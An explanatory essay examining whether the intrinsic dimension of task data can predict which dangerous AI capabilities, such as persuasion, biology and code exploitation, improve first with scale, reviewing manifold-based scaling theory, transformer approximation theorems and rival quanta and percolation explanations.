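# Forecasting which dangerous AI capabilities arrive first from the intrinsic dimension of task data

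## Scaling laws, intrinsic dimension and the forecasting question

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's error to its number of adjustable parameters, the amount of training data or the computing power used to train it. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a set of data varies. Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* that the intrinsic dimension of the data determines how quickly error falls as model size increases, with error falling faster when there are fewer dimensions.

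If that held for each task separately, researchers might be able to forecast which abilities will improve fastest as models grow by measuring the dimension of data on, for example, persuasion, biology and exploiting software flaws. AI safety researchers call all three dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm through misuse or misdirection.

### The scaling law and its parts

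A language model is trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, so better predictions give a lower loss. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss.

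When training data are plentiful, the loss of a model with N parameters follows a simple curve:

L(N) = E + A/N^α

E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is partly random. The other term, A/N^α, is the excess loss. Plotted against N on logarithmic axes, the excess loss is a straight line. The scaling exponent α sets how steeply the line falls, and the prefactor A sets its height.

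In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the results of 240 training runs from a graph in DeepMind's Chinchilla study (Hoffmann et al., 2022) and refitted the constants, finding that E is about 1.82, A about 482 and α about 0.35. With unlimited data, a model with one billion parameters would then have an excess loss of 0.36 and a total loss of 2.17. The excess would fall to 0.16 at ten billion parameters and 0.07 at a hundred billion. Each tenfold increase in parameters removes about 55% of the remaining excess but does not change E.

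The exponent α strongly affects how much more of a resource is needed to reduce loss. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) points out that halving the excess loss means multiplying the resource by 2^(1/α). That is about 7 times as many parameters when α is 0.35, and about 9,000 times as many when α is 0.076, the figure Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported for language in 2020.

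A fuller version of the formula adds a term of the same form for the number of training tokens, D. Where the distinction matters, α_N is the exponent for model size and α_D is the exponent for data.

Besiroglu and colleagues put a standard error of only 0.02 on α_N but one of 125 on the prefactor of 482. Another fit, to 217 of the Chinchilla runs, appears in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026). It gives the same α_N of 0.35, but E rises to 1.91 and α_D rises from 0.37 to 0.46. Even α_N depends on how parameters are counted. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) added a constant of up to roughly 40 million to every model's parameter count, or subtracted one, and the fitted exponent ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. An error of this kind can arise when one team counts the parameters that turn tokens into numbers and another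 leaves them out, so anyone comparing exponents between subjects has to count parameters the same way throughout.

Engineers still rely on the formula because the power laws hold over many orders of magnitude. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says the laws are influential because a developer can train a few small models, fit the curve and predict the loss of a large model before paying to train it. However, Zhao and Ren treat an exponent as a description of one family of models over the fitted range of sizes. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) also warns that exponents are not necessarily universal properties of the data, though a forecast from intrinsic dimension needs them to be close to universal.

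### What it means for data to have a dimension

A sheet of paper hanging in a curve across a room has an intrinsic dimension of two, because two numbers are enough to locate any point on it, the distance along the sheet and the distance across. Locating the same point within the room takes three numbers. The intrinsic dimension doesn't depend on the room or on how the sheet is bent.

Data can behave in the same way. A photograph of a cup on a turntable may consist of a million pixel values. If only the angle of the turntable changes between photographs, that one number determines the whole picture, and the photographs lie along a one-dimensional closed curve in a million-dimensional space. Researchers use the term "data manifold" for the curve or surface that the data lie on or near.

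An object's apparent dimension can depend on how finely one looks. A sheet of paper looks two-dimensional from across the room, but its thickness is obvious under a microscope. Sharma and Kaplan allow that a data manifold might similarly have a thin extra direction that only very large models can resolve. In that case, a dimension measured on today's models would not govern the progress of much larger ones.

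Text is made of separate symbols and doesn't vary smoothly, so the surface is in the model's internal representation instead. A language model converts the passage it has read into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passages with similar likely continuations tend to have activations that are close together. Sharma and Kaplan define the data manifold of a language model as containing only the features needed to predict the next token. A hundred ways of asking for the capital of France all have the same answer, so most of the differences between them can drop out. The dimension of text, in this sense, is the number of independent ways a passage can vary that affect what comes next.

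The intrinsic dimension therefore depends on both the data and the task, and perhaps on the model as well. The same biology papers could have one dimension for a system that sorts them by topic and another for a system that predicts their wording.

Researchers usually estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring activations. Even for general text, their estimates differ considerably. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a dimension of roughly 15 to 22 for models of 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, while Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in GPT-type models.

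### The forecast as a chain of four claims

To get from a measured dimension to a list of capabilities in order of arrival, a forecaster has to accept four claims.

1. **A task has a dimension.** Persuasion, code exploitation and biology each come with a body of data whose intrinsic dimension has some bearing on the ability in question.
2. **Researchers can measure it.** The estimates are accurate enough to tell one task from another, and they are available before the dangerous ability appears.
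3. **The dimension sets the exponent.** Sharma and Kaplan's formula is α_N ≈ 4/d, where d is the intrinsic dimension; they derive it by treating the network as a device that cuts the manifold into ever smaller patches.
4. **The exponent sets the order.** The task whose loss falls fastest is the first to reach its capability threshold, the level of performance at which observers count a capability as having arrived.

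Suppose one task has a dimension of 10 and another a dimension of 40. The formula gives them exponents of 0.4 and 0.1. A model ten times larger would keep 40% of its excess loss on the first task and 79% on the second. Halving the excess loss would take about 6 times as many parameters for the first task and about 1,000 times as many for the second. On these figures, the forecaster would expect the capability for the ten-dimensional task to arrive first.

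The forecast needs all four claims, and none is safe to assume. Measurement error alone could make it wrong. Under the same formula, halving the excess loss takes 32 times as many parameters if the dimension is 20 and nearly six million times as many if it is 90, and both dimensions are close to published estimates for ordinary text. The exponent alone also doesn't determine the order in which capabilities arrive, because a task that improves slowly can still cross its threshold first if it starts close to it. Later sections test each claim.

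### Why the order matters

Developers and governments cannot prepare for every capability at once. An evaluation of persuasion needs human participants. One for biology needs specialists and sometimes laboratory work, and one for code exploitation needs isolated computers running vulnerable software. Safeguards do not transfer well either: a filter that blocks questions about pathogens does nothing to stop a model from finding a flaw in a web server. Somebody has to decide which to build first, and a ranking would help even if it came without dates. (It would not settle the matter, since a capability expected second may deserve the earlier effort if it could do far more damage.)

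The loss curve alone helps little with this decision. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, see a danger in being able to predict overall performance but not individual capabilities. Predictable gains encourage developers to keep scaling, though nobody can say with much precision which risks the next model will bring. They also ask how a practitioner with limited resources should choose the few evaluations that reveal the most.

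The mismatch persists. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that total loss can be predicted before training, but that the same kind of extrapolation fails for individual capabilities because they can change suddenly. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes the same pattern within a single training run, where the loss declines smoothly but the ability appears abruptly. Intrinsic dimension is appealing largely because it might extend the predictability of the loss to particular tasks.

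### What theorists have yet to settle

Anwar and colleagues listed more than 200 research questions, and two of them bear directly on the proposal.

One question is whether a single theory can unify three explanations of power-law scaling. The first is the manifold explanation described above. The kernel-spectrum explanation breaks the function a network must learn into components and derives the power law from how quickly their importance declines. The long-tail explanation starts from the observation that data contain a few common patterns and many rare ones, which a model has to learn separately.

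Later work has connected some of these explanations. Zhao and Ren link the manifold explanation to the kernel-spectrum one by deriving the decay of a spectrum from the dimension of a manifold, for one class of smooth surfaces. However, their exponent for data also depends on how rare each feature is, which they assume separately. In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) derive separate laws for model size, data and compute from one long-tailed distribution of pattern frequencies, but they object that manifold-based methods often overlook rare, discrete patterns. Their account looks more like a replacement for the manifold explanation than a merger with it.

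The other question is how far the data distribution bounds the exponent, whatever the architecture. Two answers from 2026 point in opposite directions:

- Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict α_D from two statistics of a text: how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how much each extra stretch of context reduces uncertainty about the next token. Their predictions matched the curves of models that they trained on two quite different collections of text.
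- Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that generic features of current language models fix the exponents, with values near one-third for both model size and data, and that the data mainly change the prefactors.

Either answer would make it hard to forecast from intrinsic dimension. If Liu and Gore are right, persuasion, code exploitation and biology share roughly the same exponent, so dimension cannot be used to rank them. If Cagnetta and colleagues are right, subjects may well have different exponents, but forecasters should measure statistics of the text rather than its intrinsic dimension.

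Another difficulty, according to Anwar and colleagues, is that existing theories mostly describe what happens when a single resource is scarce. They think the most important case for forecasting capabilities is when models and datasets grow together, which is how developers scale them.

### Whether anyone has published such a ranking

Apparently nobody has forecast which dangerous capabilities will arrive first by ranking them by the intrinsic dimension of their task data. A few searches of preprints and the general web, up to early December 2026, found no such forecast, but they did not cover forums or news archives separately, so an informal attempt may exist.

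The closest work is an appendix to *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (Miñoza, Legara and Monterola, 2026), which compares the dimensions of mathematics, language and video. It converts exponents from published scaling curves into dimensions with the formula d = 2/α_N. Sharma and Kaplan's formula would double every figure, as the last column of the table shows.

| Domain | α_N | Dimension as 2/α_N | Dimension as 4/α_N |
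|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.38 | 5.3 | 10.5 |
| Language (Chinchilla, 2022) | 0.35 | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| Video | 0.24 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| Language (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) | 0.076 | 26.3 | 52.6 |

None of these domains is a dangerous capability, and the method infers intrinsic dimension from scaling exponents rather than predicting the exponents. A forecaster who already has the exponents can rank the domains by them, so the conversion adds nothing. Language also appears on two curves, just behind mathematics on one and far behind video on the other. Miñoza and colleagues attribute the higher figure to large models trained on too little data, and they describe all the values as order-of-magnitude estimates. Part of the gap may also come from how parameters are counted. Schaeffer and colleagues cite an analysis in which including the parameters that represent tokens raised a fitted exponent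 from 0.135 to 0.366.

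## The view that the dimension of the data sets the rate of improvement

Sharma and Kaplan, physicists at Johns Hopkins University, wanted to explain why loss falls as a power law, why it does so over so many orders of magnitude, and why quite different architectures trained on the same data have similar exponents. They proposed that a trained network fits a function on a low-dimensional surface, and that extra parameters let it fit the function in finer detail. Brill (2024), who proposes a competing theory, calls the approach influential. Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter's *Theoretical models that predict scaling laws* that any theory of scaling probably has to assume some simplicity in the world, and that a low-dimensional manifold is "a pretty natural place to start".

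### From cells to an exponent

The derivation begins with the problem of approximating a function f with a limited number of adjustable constants, without assuming a neural network. The function assigns a number to every point of a d-dimensional cube whose sides have length 1.

Dividing the cube into smaller cubes, or cells, of side s takes N = s^(−d) cells, so each cell has side s = N^(−1/d). With 100 cells, the side is 0.1 in two dimensions but 0.63 in ten, which is more than half the side of the original cube.

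The crudest approximation uses one constant per cell. Suppose f is Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. Within a cell, the constant can be wrong by an amount proportional to s, so the squared error is of order s². Substituting N^(−1/d) for s gives a loss that falls as N^(−2/d).

A better approximation uses a sloping linear piece in each cell. If f is smooth, the piece can match its slope, and the remaining error comes from the curvature of f, which contributes an error of order s². The squared error is then of order s⁴:

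L ∝ s⁴ = N^(−4/d), so α_N = 4/d

Halving the side of the cells therefore cuts the squared error to a quarter with constant pieces and to a sixteenth with linear ones. More generally, polynomial pieces of degree k and a loss that raises the error to the power p give an exponent of (k + 1)p/d. The 4 in the formula is 2 for linear pieces times 2 for squared error, so only d comes from the data.

Sharma and Kaplan extend the argument from the cube to real networks in two more steps, and they describe the resulting theory as conjectural. First, they take the number of parameters as the effective number of cells. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged, so they compute piecewise linear functions. Such a function may have far more pieces than the network has parameters, but training cannot adjust the pieces independently.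 Second, they assume that the network maps its raw input onto the data manifold, which replaces the cube, so d becomes the intrinsic dimension.

Language models minimise cross-entropy instead of squared error, but the power comes out the same. Cross-entropy is the sum of the entropy of the text, which is the irreducible loss, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The excess loss is therefore the divergence. Write the model's probability for token i as f_i + δ_i, where f_i is the true probability and δ_i the error. Expanding the divergence in powers of the errors gives a first-order term of −Σδ_i, which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The leading term is

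½ Σ δ_i²/f_i

This is a weighted squared error. If the true probabilities vary smoothly and the network's token scores are piecewise linear, each δ_i is of order s², so the excess loss is of order s⁴, as before.

The argument gives an upper bound on the loss, so the exponent α_N should be at least about 4/d. Sharma and Kaplan expect equality when the function has no special structure. A function with simple structure can be much easier to learn. In the extreme case, a function that is linear over the whole cube needs only one piece, whatever the dimension. The measured dimension can also be too high, because there may be no single layer that compresses all the data onto the manifold, or because a transformer may superimpose several manifolds in the same activations. For language, the measured dimension is far above the 53 implied by the exponent.

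Under the inequality, a low dimension implies fast improvement, but a high dimension leaves open whether improvement will be fast or slow. A safety team could reasonably take a low figure for pathogen biology as a warning, but a high figure would not be reassuring because improvement could still be fast.

### What the formula implies

If the floor is also the true value, halving the excess loss takes 2^(d/4) times as many parameters.

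| Intrinsic dimension | α_N = 4/d | Parameters needed to halve excess loss | Excess loss left after a tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 4 times as many | 32% |
| 20 | 0.20 | 32 times as many | 63% |
| 53 | 0.075 | about 9,700 times as many | 84% |

The top row corresponds to an exponent that Sharma and Kaplan cite for image classification, and the bottom row to the 2020 exponent for language. Every four extra dimensions double the parameters needed, so overestimating the dimension by four makes the task appear to need twice as many parameters as it does.

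The same arithmetic may explain why power laws last so long. Doubling the resolution, by halving the side of every cell, takes 2^d times as many parameters. When d is 53, that is about nine quadrillion times as many, so a model can grow by many orders of magnitude while its resolution improves only slightly. Sharma and Kaplan predict that the logarithm of the largest size at which the power law holds grows in proportion to d. On this view, performance on a high-dimensional task improves slowly and steadily for a very long time, while loss on a low-dimensional task soon gets close to its irreducible level.

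The theory also explains why different architectures improve at similar rates. If the dataset and the task largely determine the manifold, a new architecture should mostly change the height of the loss curve, not its slope. Transformers and LSTMs, an older design for processing sequences, behave roughly like this on text. A dimension measured on today's architecture might therefore also hold for its successor, which would make it useful for forecasting. This isn't guaranteed, because the theory also predicts that the best architectures will be those whose representations have fewer dimensions.

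### Tasks made of several parts

Most dangerous capabilities combine several skills. Exploiting a program, for example, might involve reading unfamiliar code, spotting a flaw and writing an input that triggers it. The journal version of *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2022) sets out the theory's rule for such cases.

Suppose the data manifold is a product of parts that vary independently, with dimensions d_1, d_2 and so on, and that the function to be learned is a sum of functions that each depend on one part. The dimension of the whole is the sum of the separate dimensions. A network, however, can handle each part in its own block of units and add the results in the last layer. The exponent is then

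α_N = 4/max(d_i)

The excess loss is a sum of terms, one for each part of the task. The term for the part with the most dimensions shrinks most slowly, so it eventually makes up nearly all of the remaining excess loss. In one of Sharma and Kaplan's tests, a network that learned the sum of two three-input functions had a measured dimension of 5.5, but the dimension inferred from its scaling exponent was about 2.5.

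Suppose a capability needs three skills, with dimensions of 10, 12 and 20. A forecaster who pooled the data would measure a dimension of about 42 and conclude that halving the excess loss takes some 1,450 times as many parameters, whereas under the product rule it takes 32 times as many. Pooling can thus make a task look slow to improve merely because it is broad, so the forecaster has to break the task into parts before measuring dimension. Under the same rule, if persuasion and code exploitation both depended on the same hardest skill, they would have the same exponent however much they differed otherwise.

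Real capabilities may not meet the conditions. The code that contains a flaw also determines which input will trigger it, so the second and third skills in the example are not independent. Sharma and Kaplan think it less clear that a network could learn to separate the parts when the loss is not a sum over them, though it may still be possible. An attack also succeeds only if every step succeeds, which is different from adding up losses. When each step rarely fails, the chance that the whole attack fails is close to the sum of the steps' chances of failing, so something like the rule might hold for a very capable model and not for a weak one. The part that improves most slowly dominates the loss only in the long run, because the prefactors determine which part contributes most at any given size.

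### When dimension matters and when it does not

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer, Sharma, Kaplan et al., 2021) examines how a model's loss scales when either parameters or data are scarce and the other is plentiful. It identifies four regimes, and the dimension of the data affects the scaling exponent in only two of them.

| What grows | What stays fixed | Regime | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
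| Data | A small model, with far more data than parameters | Variance-limited | 1 |
| Model width | A small dataset, with a very wide network | Variance-limited | 1 in width |
| Data | A very large model | Resolution-limited | Proportional to 1/d |
| Model size | A nearly unlimited dataset | Resolution-limited | Proportional to 1/d |

Variance-limited scaling comes from random error. A small model trained on a random sample of D examples ends up with slightly different parameters from those it would have learned from unlimited data. These differences average out to zero, so their first-order effect on the loss cancels. The remaining effect depends on their squares, which shrink in proportion to 1/D. The gap between the model's loss and the loss it would reach with unlimited data therefore shrinks with an exponent of 1, whatever the data are about. A similar argument applies to width, the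 number of units in each layer, because the predictions of a wide network fluctuate around those of an infinitely wide one with a variance proportional to 1/width.

Persuasion, biology and code would all have the same exponent in the variance-limited regime, so a forecaster could not infer their dimensions from a scaling curve fitted there. Bahri and colleagues consider the resolution-limited regime closer to how developers train real networks.

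In that regime, the training examples are points spread over the d-dimensional manifold. Halving the distance between neighboring points takes 2^d times as many examples, so the distance from a new point to its nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d), where D is the number of examples. If the network reproduces every training example exactly, and the network, the true function and the loss are Lipschitz, the loss on the new point is at most a constant multiple of that distance. Bahri and colleagues proved this bound for data and an equivalent one for model size.

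The proven exponent is only 1/d, and the figure of 4/d depends on a further argument about typical cases. Near a training example, the loss of a smooth model can be expanded in powers of the distance from that example. The lowest power with a nonzero coefficient, divided by d, gives the exponent. That power is at least 2, and generally at least 4 if the network is a good piecewise linear approximation. This reasoning is easy to get wrong. Shah withdrew his own derivation of 2/d in the Alignment Newsletter after a reader challenged it, and a later commenter traced the dispute to the difference between squared and absolute error.

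Bahri and colleagues also derived the exponents from the kernel-spectrum explanation of scaling. A very wide network behaves like a linear model, which multiplies fixed features by adjustable weights and adds them up. The model's kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are in terms of those features. A kernel decomposes into independent patterns, each with an eigenvalue that measures its importance. In many cases the eigenvalues decline as a power law, with the i-th largest proportional to i^(−(1+α_K)). A model with P features captures roughly the P most important patterns, and adding up the eigenvalues of the patterns it misses gives a loss proportional to P^(−α_K). Limiting the number of training examples has the same effect as limiting the number of features, so α_K is also the exponent for data.

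Under a classical result that goes back to the mathematician Hermann Weyl, the eigenvalues of a t-times differentiable kernel on a d-dimensional space must decline at least as fast as n^(−(1+t/d)). A kernel that only just satisfies this limit gives α_K = t/d. The dimension matters because the number of distinct waves up to a given frequency grows as the frequency to the power d. A model of high-dimensional data therefore has a very large number of equally coarse patterns to learn before it gets to the finer ones.

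Two different arguments lead to an exponent proportional to 1/d, which strengthens the case that the dimension of the data sets the rate of improvement. Both assume a typical function, though, and the kernel argument gives this exponent only if the eigenvalues decline as slowly as the limit allows.

### Theorems for transformers

Sharma and Kaplan's argument fits ReLU networks best, and current language models are transformers. Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, supplied proofs for a class of transformers. They make these assumptions:

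- The data lie on a bounded d-dimensional manifold that does not fold back too closely on itself. (The technical condition is positive "reach": every point close enough to the manifold has a single nearest point on it.)
- The function to be learned is β-Hölder, with β greater than 0 and at most 1. Moving a distance r changes the correct answer by at most a constant times r^β. A β of 1 is the Lipschitz condition, and smaller values allow rougher functions.
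- The training examples are independent, their answers contain no noise, and the loss is squared error.
- Training finds the network in the class that fits the examples best.

One theorem is that a transformer with about ε^(−d/β) parameters is enough to keep the error below ε everywhere. The proof covers the manifold with overlapping patches, flattens each patch onto a d-dimensional cube, divides the cube into cells and assigns one constant to each cell. This is the crude version of Sharma and Kaplan's construction, built from transformer components. The number of transformer blocks needed grows only with the logarithm of d and does not depend on ε.

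The second theorem adds the effect of limited data. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss is at most

N^(−2β/d) + N/D

The first term is the error from having too few parameters to resolve the function. The second is the error from having too few examples to determine the parameters. When data are plentiful only the first term matters, which gives

α_N = 2β/d

When data are scarce, a larger model helps with the first term and hurts with the second. The best size balances the two, at N = D^(d/(2β+d)), and the loss then falls with the exponent

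α_D = 2β/(2β + d)

With a dimension of 20 and a β of 1, α_N is 0.10 and α_D is 0.091. The two formulas also imply that α_D = α_N/(1 + α_N), so a forecaster who knows one exponent can predict the other without knowing the dimension or the smoothness.

These results are stronger than a heuristic argument, but they don't fully cover language models. Havrilla and Liao leave a bound for cross-entropy to future work, although Sharma and Kaplan's expansion suggests that the power would be the same. The theorems also apply to the best-fitting network in the class, which real training may not find. And because they are upper bounds on the loss, they too allow faster improvement.

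#### Why one formula has a 2 and the other a 4

With β equal to 1, Havrilla and Liao's exponent for model size is 2/d, half of Sharma and Kaplan's, because they assume a less smooth function. They require only that the function be Lipschitz, so it may have kinks everywhere. Sloping pieces then generally fit it no better than flat ones, and the squared error is of order s². Sharma and Kaplan assume a function with bounded curvature, for which sloping pieces reduce the squared error to order s⁴. In the formula 2β/d, that corresponds to a β of 2, which is outside the range of Havrilla and Liao's theorems.

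The choice of formula has a large effect on absolute forecasts. For a task with a dimension of 20, halving the excess loss takes 32 times as many parameters under one formula and 1,024 times as many under the other. The ranking of tasks would be the same under both formulas if every task had the same smoothness, because the constant would then be the same for all of them.

Dimension alone can give the wrong order if smoothness differs between tasks. A task with a dimension of 20 and a β of 2 has an exponent of 0.20, while one with a dimension of 12 and a β of 1 has an exponent of 0.17, so performance improves faster on the task with more dimensions. Under the theory, the order depends on the ratio β/d. There is reason to expect β to vary, because changing a single character can turn safe code into vulnerable code, while a persuasive essay usually stays persuasive when a word changes. Havrilla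 and Liao assume a β of 1 for all text and say that better estimates would probably improve their predictions.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Some of the largest recent models are mixtures of experts. They contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has hundreds of billions of parameters but uses only tens of billions for each token. The theory needs a rule for which of these numbers counts as the model's size.

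Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, argues for measuring model size by active parameters, those the model uses for a given token. This measure gives the same exponents as Havrilla and Liao's. The approximation theorem allows any positive β, so it includes Sharma and Kaplan's smoother functions. The theorem assumes that the router can divide the manifold into regions and assign a few experts to each.

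Routing adds a third term to the bound on the loss to account for the number of ways the router could assign tokens to experts. For a model with M experts, of which k are active, the term grows with k·log(eM/k) and is inversely proportional to the amount of data. Because M appears only inside the logarithm, adding experts raises the bound only slightly.

Small-scale experiments partly contradict this. With four active experts, increasing the total number of experts from 16 to 64 lowered the loss from 2.73 to 2.37, a gain that a forecaster who counted only active parameters would have missed. Zoubeirou a Mayaki attributes it to specialisation among the experts, which a worst-case analysis does not capture.

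The more useful addition for forecasting is an exponent for computing power. Havrilla and Liao had left that question open, and Anwar and colleagues regard joint growth of models and data as the case that matters most. If training compute is proportional to active parameters times data, and a developer splits it optimally between the two, the bound on the loss falls as compute to the power −β/(β + d). For a dimension of 20 and a β of 2, halving the excess loss takes 32 times as many active parameters and 64 times as much data, or 2,048 times as much compute. For a dimension of 8 and the same β, the figures are 4, 8 and 32. The order of the two tasks is the same as before, but the gap between them is much wider when measured in compute.

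### The argument for forecasting from dimension

Havrilla and Liao write that their results improve the ability to "theoretically and safely predict future capabilities". They do not forecast any particular capability, but the theory supports a fairly strong argument for trying to do so.

The measurement takes little compute, because a researcher only has to run text that represents the task through a trained model and compare the activations in its last layer. For language, Sharma and Kaplan used 10,000 activation vectors from a model with 117 million parameters. Havrilla and Liao trained their own model of about the same size and did all their training on four workstation graphics cards. A small academic group or a government institute could afford to make the measurement for dozens of subjects.

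The dimension can be estimated from a single small model instead of the usual series of models of increasing size, because the theory predicts that every model within the range of the power law maps the data onto a manifold of the same dimension. In the experiments where Sharma and Kaplan checked this, the estimates varied by about 10% with network size. An error of that size would be tolerable for low dimensions. At a dimension of 20, it changes the number of parameters needed to halve the excess loss by a factor of about 1.4.

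The most attractive feature of this view is that it could let researchers forecast a capability before any model has it. A test of whether models can write a working exploit shows no trend while every model scores zero, but researchers can still measure the dimension of the models' activations when they read vulnerable code. If larger models will share that dimension, researchers can use it to estimate the rate of improvement years before the first success. The model only has to read the material, so researchers never need to elicit a dangerous answer or recruit people to test whether a model can persuade them.

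This case is strongest for pretraining, where the model learns to predict a large, fixed body of text. Sharma and Kaplan suggest that fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, might refine a small region of a manifold the model has already learned. They are less sure about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions. The data then change as the model improves, so there may be no fixed manifold whose dimension a researcher could measure in advance.

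## Rival explanations of scaling exponents

Excess loss can fall as a power law when data has low intrinsic dimension, but Brill and Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, name two other properties that can produce the same result. One is a hierarchy among concepts, and the other is sparsity, which means that any one concept matters for only a few predictions. The cause is therefore hard to infer from the power law alone. A forecaster would need to measure different things under each explanation, and would often predict that capabilities arrive in a different order.

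### Skills learned in order of frequency

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that what a language model learns breaks down into indivisible units called quanta, such as the fact needed to complete a sentence about the boiling point of ethanol or the procedure needed to complete a sum. A model either has a quantum or lacks it. Some quanta improve more predictions than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first. A larger model also learns less useful ones.

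The power law in the loss comes from a power law in how often the quanta help. Rank them by frequency, and suppose that the k-th quantum helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)). Suppose also that each one reduces the loss by the same amount on the tokens where it helps. The excess loss of a model that has learned the first n quanta then comes from all the quanta it still lacks, and adding up their frequencies gives

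excess loss ∝ n^(−α)

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, so α_N = α. For data, if a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, D examples are enough to learn every quantum above a certain frequency. The number of quanta above that frequency grows as D^(1/(1+α)), so α_D = α/(1 + α).

Neither formula includes dimension. Under both, rare skills arrive late even if they are simple. A skill that helps a tenth as often needs ten times as much data and, with the α of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured for one family of language models, about eight times as many parameters.

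The quanta theory can reverse a forecast based on dimension. Suppose a laboratory skill has a dimension of 8 and helps predict one token in ten million, while a persuasion skill has a dimension of 40 and helps predict one token in a thousand. Sharma and Kaplan's formula gives the laboratory skill an exponent of 0.5 and the persuasion skill an exponent of 0.1, so the laboratory skill should improve much faster. Under the quanta theory, the persuasion skill arrives first, because it is used more often and so takes 10,000 times less data to learn.

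Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast a capability by estimating how often the skill would help with prediction in the training text. On that basis, persuasion would probably come early, because it helps to predict advertisements, opinion columns and online arguments. Skills that help only with specialist laboratory protocols would come later. Counting documents about a subject would not be enough, because the same skill can help to predict text on other subjects. For example, tracing a variable through a program is useful for finding security flaws, but it also helps to predict millions of ordinary programs. Developers could also change the order by filtering out papers on pathogens, which would make biology skills useful less often, or by adding code, which would make coding skills useful more often.

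#### Evidence for quanta

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks. Each input consisted of a label for the subtask and 100 random bits. The correct answer was whether three particular bits had an odd or even sum, and each subtask used a different set of three. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with an α of 0.4.

The average loss fell roughly as a power law as the networks or datasets grew. On each subtask, however, a network made no progress below a certain scale and succeeded above it, and networks generally learned the common subtasks first. The theory predicted the exponents less accurately. For the number of training steps, it predicted 0.29, but the measured value was about 0.45 because networks learned the rare subtasks faster than expected. The measured exponent for data was also higher than predicted when α was small.

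Testing on real language is harder because nobody knows what the quanta are. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small model predicted confidently and correctly. For each token they computed the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on that token. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, assuming that the model used the same internal mechanism for them. Many of the groups made sense, such as one made up of tokens that continued a numerical sequence.

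If the groups are quanta, their sizes should fall with rank at a slope of −1.083, given the measured α_N of 0.083. The measured slope was about −1.24. Michaud and colleagues consider the two figures compatible because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, but even an uncertainty of 0.2 would make the slope compatible with any α from 0.04 to 0.44. This range includes both the 2020 exponent for language (0.076) and the Chinchilla one (0.35), so the test could hardly have failed. On the artificial dataset, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave −1.1. The expected slope is also uncertain. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) refitted the same models with an allowance for irreducible loss, and the exponent nearly doubled.

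Michaud and colleagues think the theory's riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns is discrete. When they tracked individual tokens across models of different sizes, the loss on some dropped at one particular size, but more often it improved at several. They explain this by suggesting that most tokens depend on several quanta, but acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

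The quantization model treats the skills a network learns, called quanta, as independent, although some may require others. A model might learn to write exploits only after learning a rarer skill they depend on, in which case a forecast based on how often exploits appear in the training text would be too early. A capability that needs several quanta would improve gradually if they are far apart in the frequency ranking and appear suddenly if they are close together.

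### Clusters in the data

Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequencies of quanta follow a power law. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, tries to derive that power law, and in doing so connects quanta to the data manifold. He uses percolation theory, the study of the clusters that form when the sites of a grid are filled at random.

In Brill's version, each site is a possible input to the model. Two neighbouring inputs belong to the same cluster if one rule gives the right answer for both. Writing a sonnet and choosing a chess move require different rules, so they fall into different clusters. Brill assumes that the format of the input is unrelated to the structure of the world it describes. This lets Brill treat each link between neighbours as random, with probability p.

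The value of p determines what the data look like:

- **At or below a critical value**, the data form many separate clusters. At the critical value itself, cluster sizes follow a power law. Each cluster is a skill to learn, and larger clusters account for more of the loss, as common quanta do.
- **Above the critical value**, one giant cluster takes over. The model has a single function to learn on a single surface, as in Sharma and Kaplan's theory.

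Brill expects real datasets to be close to the critical value because people collect datasets that are both useful and feasible to learn. Far below that value, a model has almost nothing to generalise from, and far above it, the data vary in so many directions that learning is very slow.

For grids of six or more dimensions, clusters at the critical value have an intrinsic dimension of 4, according to standard results. Brill calculates that the size of the k-th largest cluster is proportional to k^(−2), which corresponds to an α of 1 in the quanta formula.

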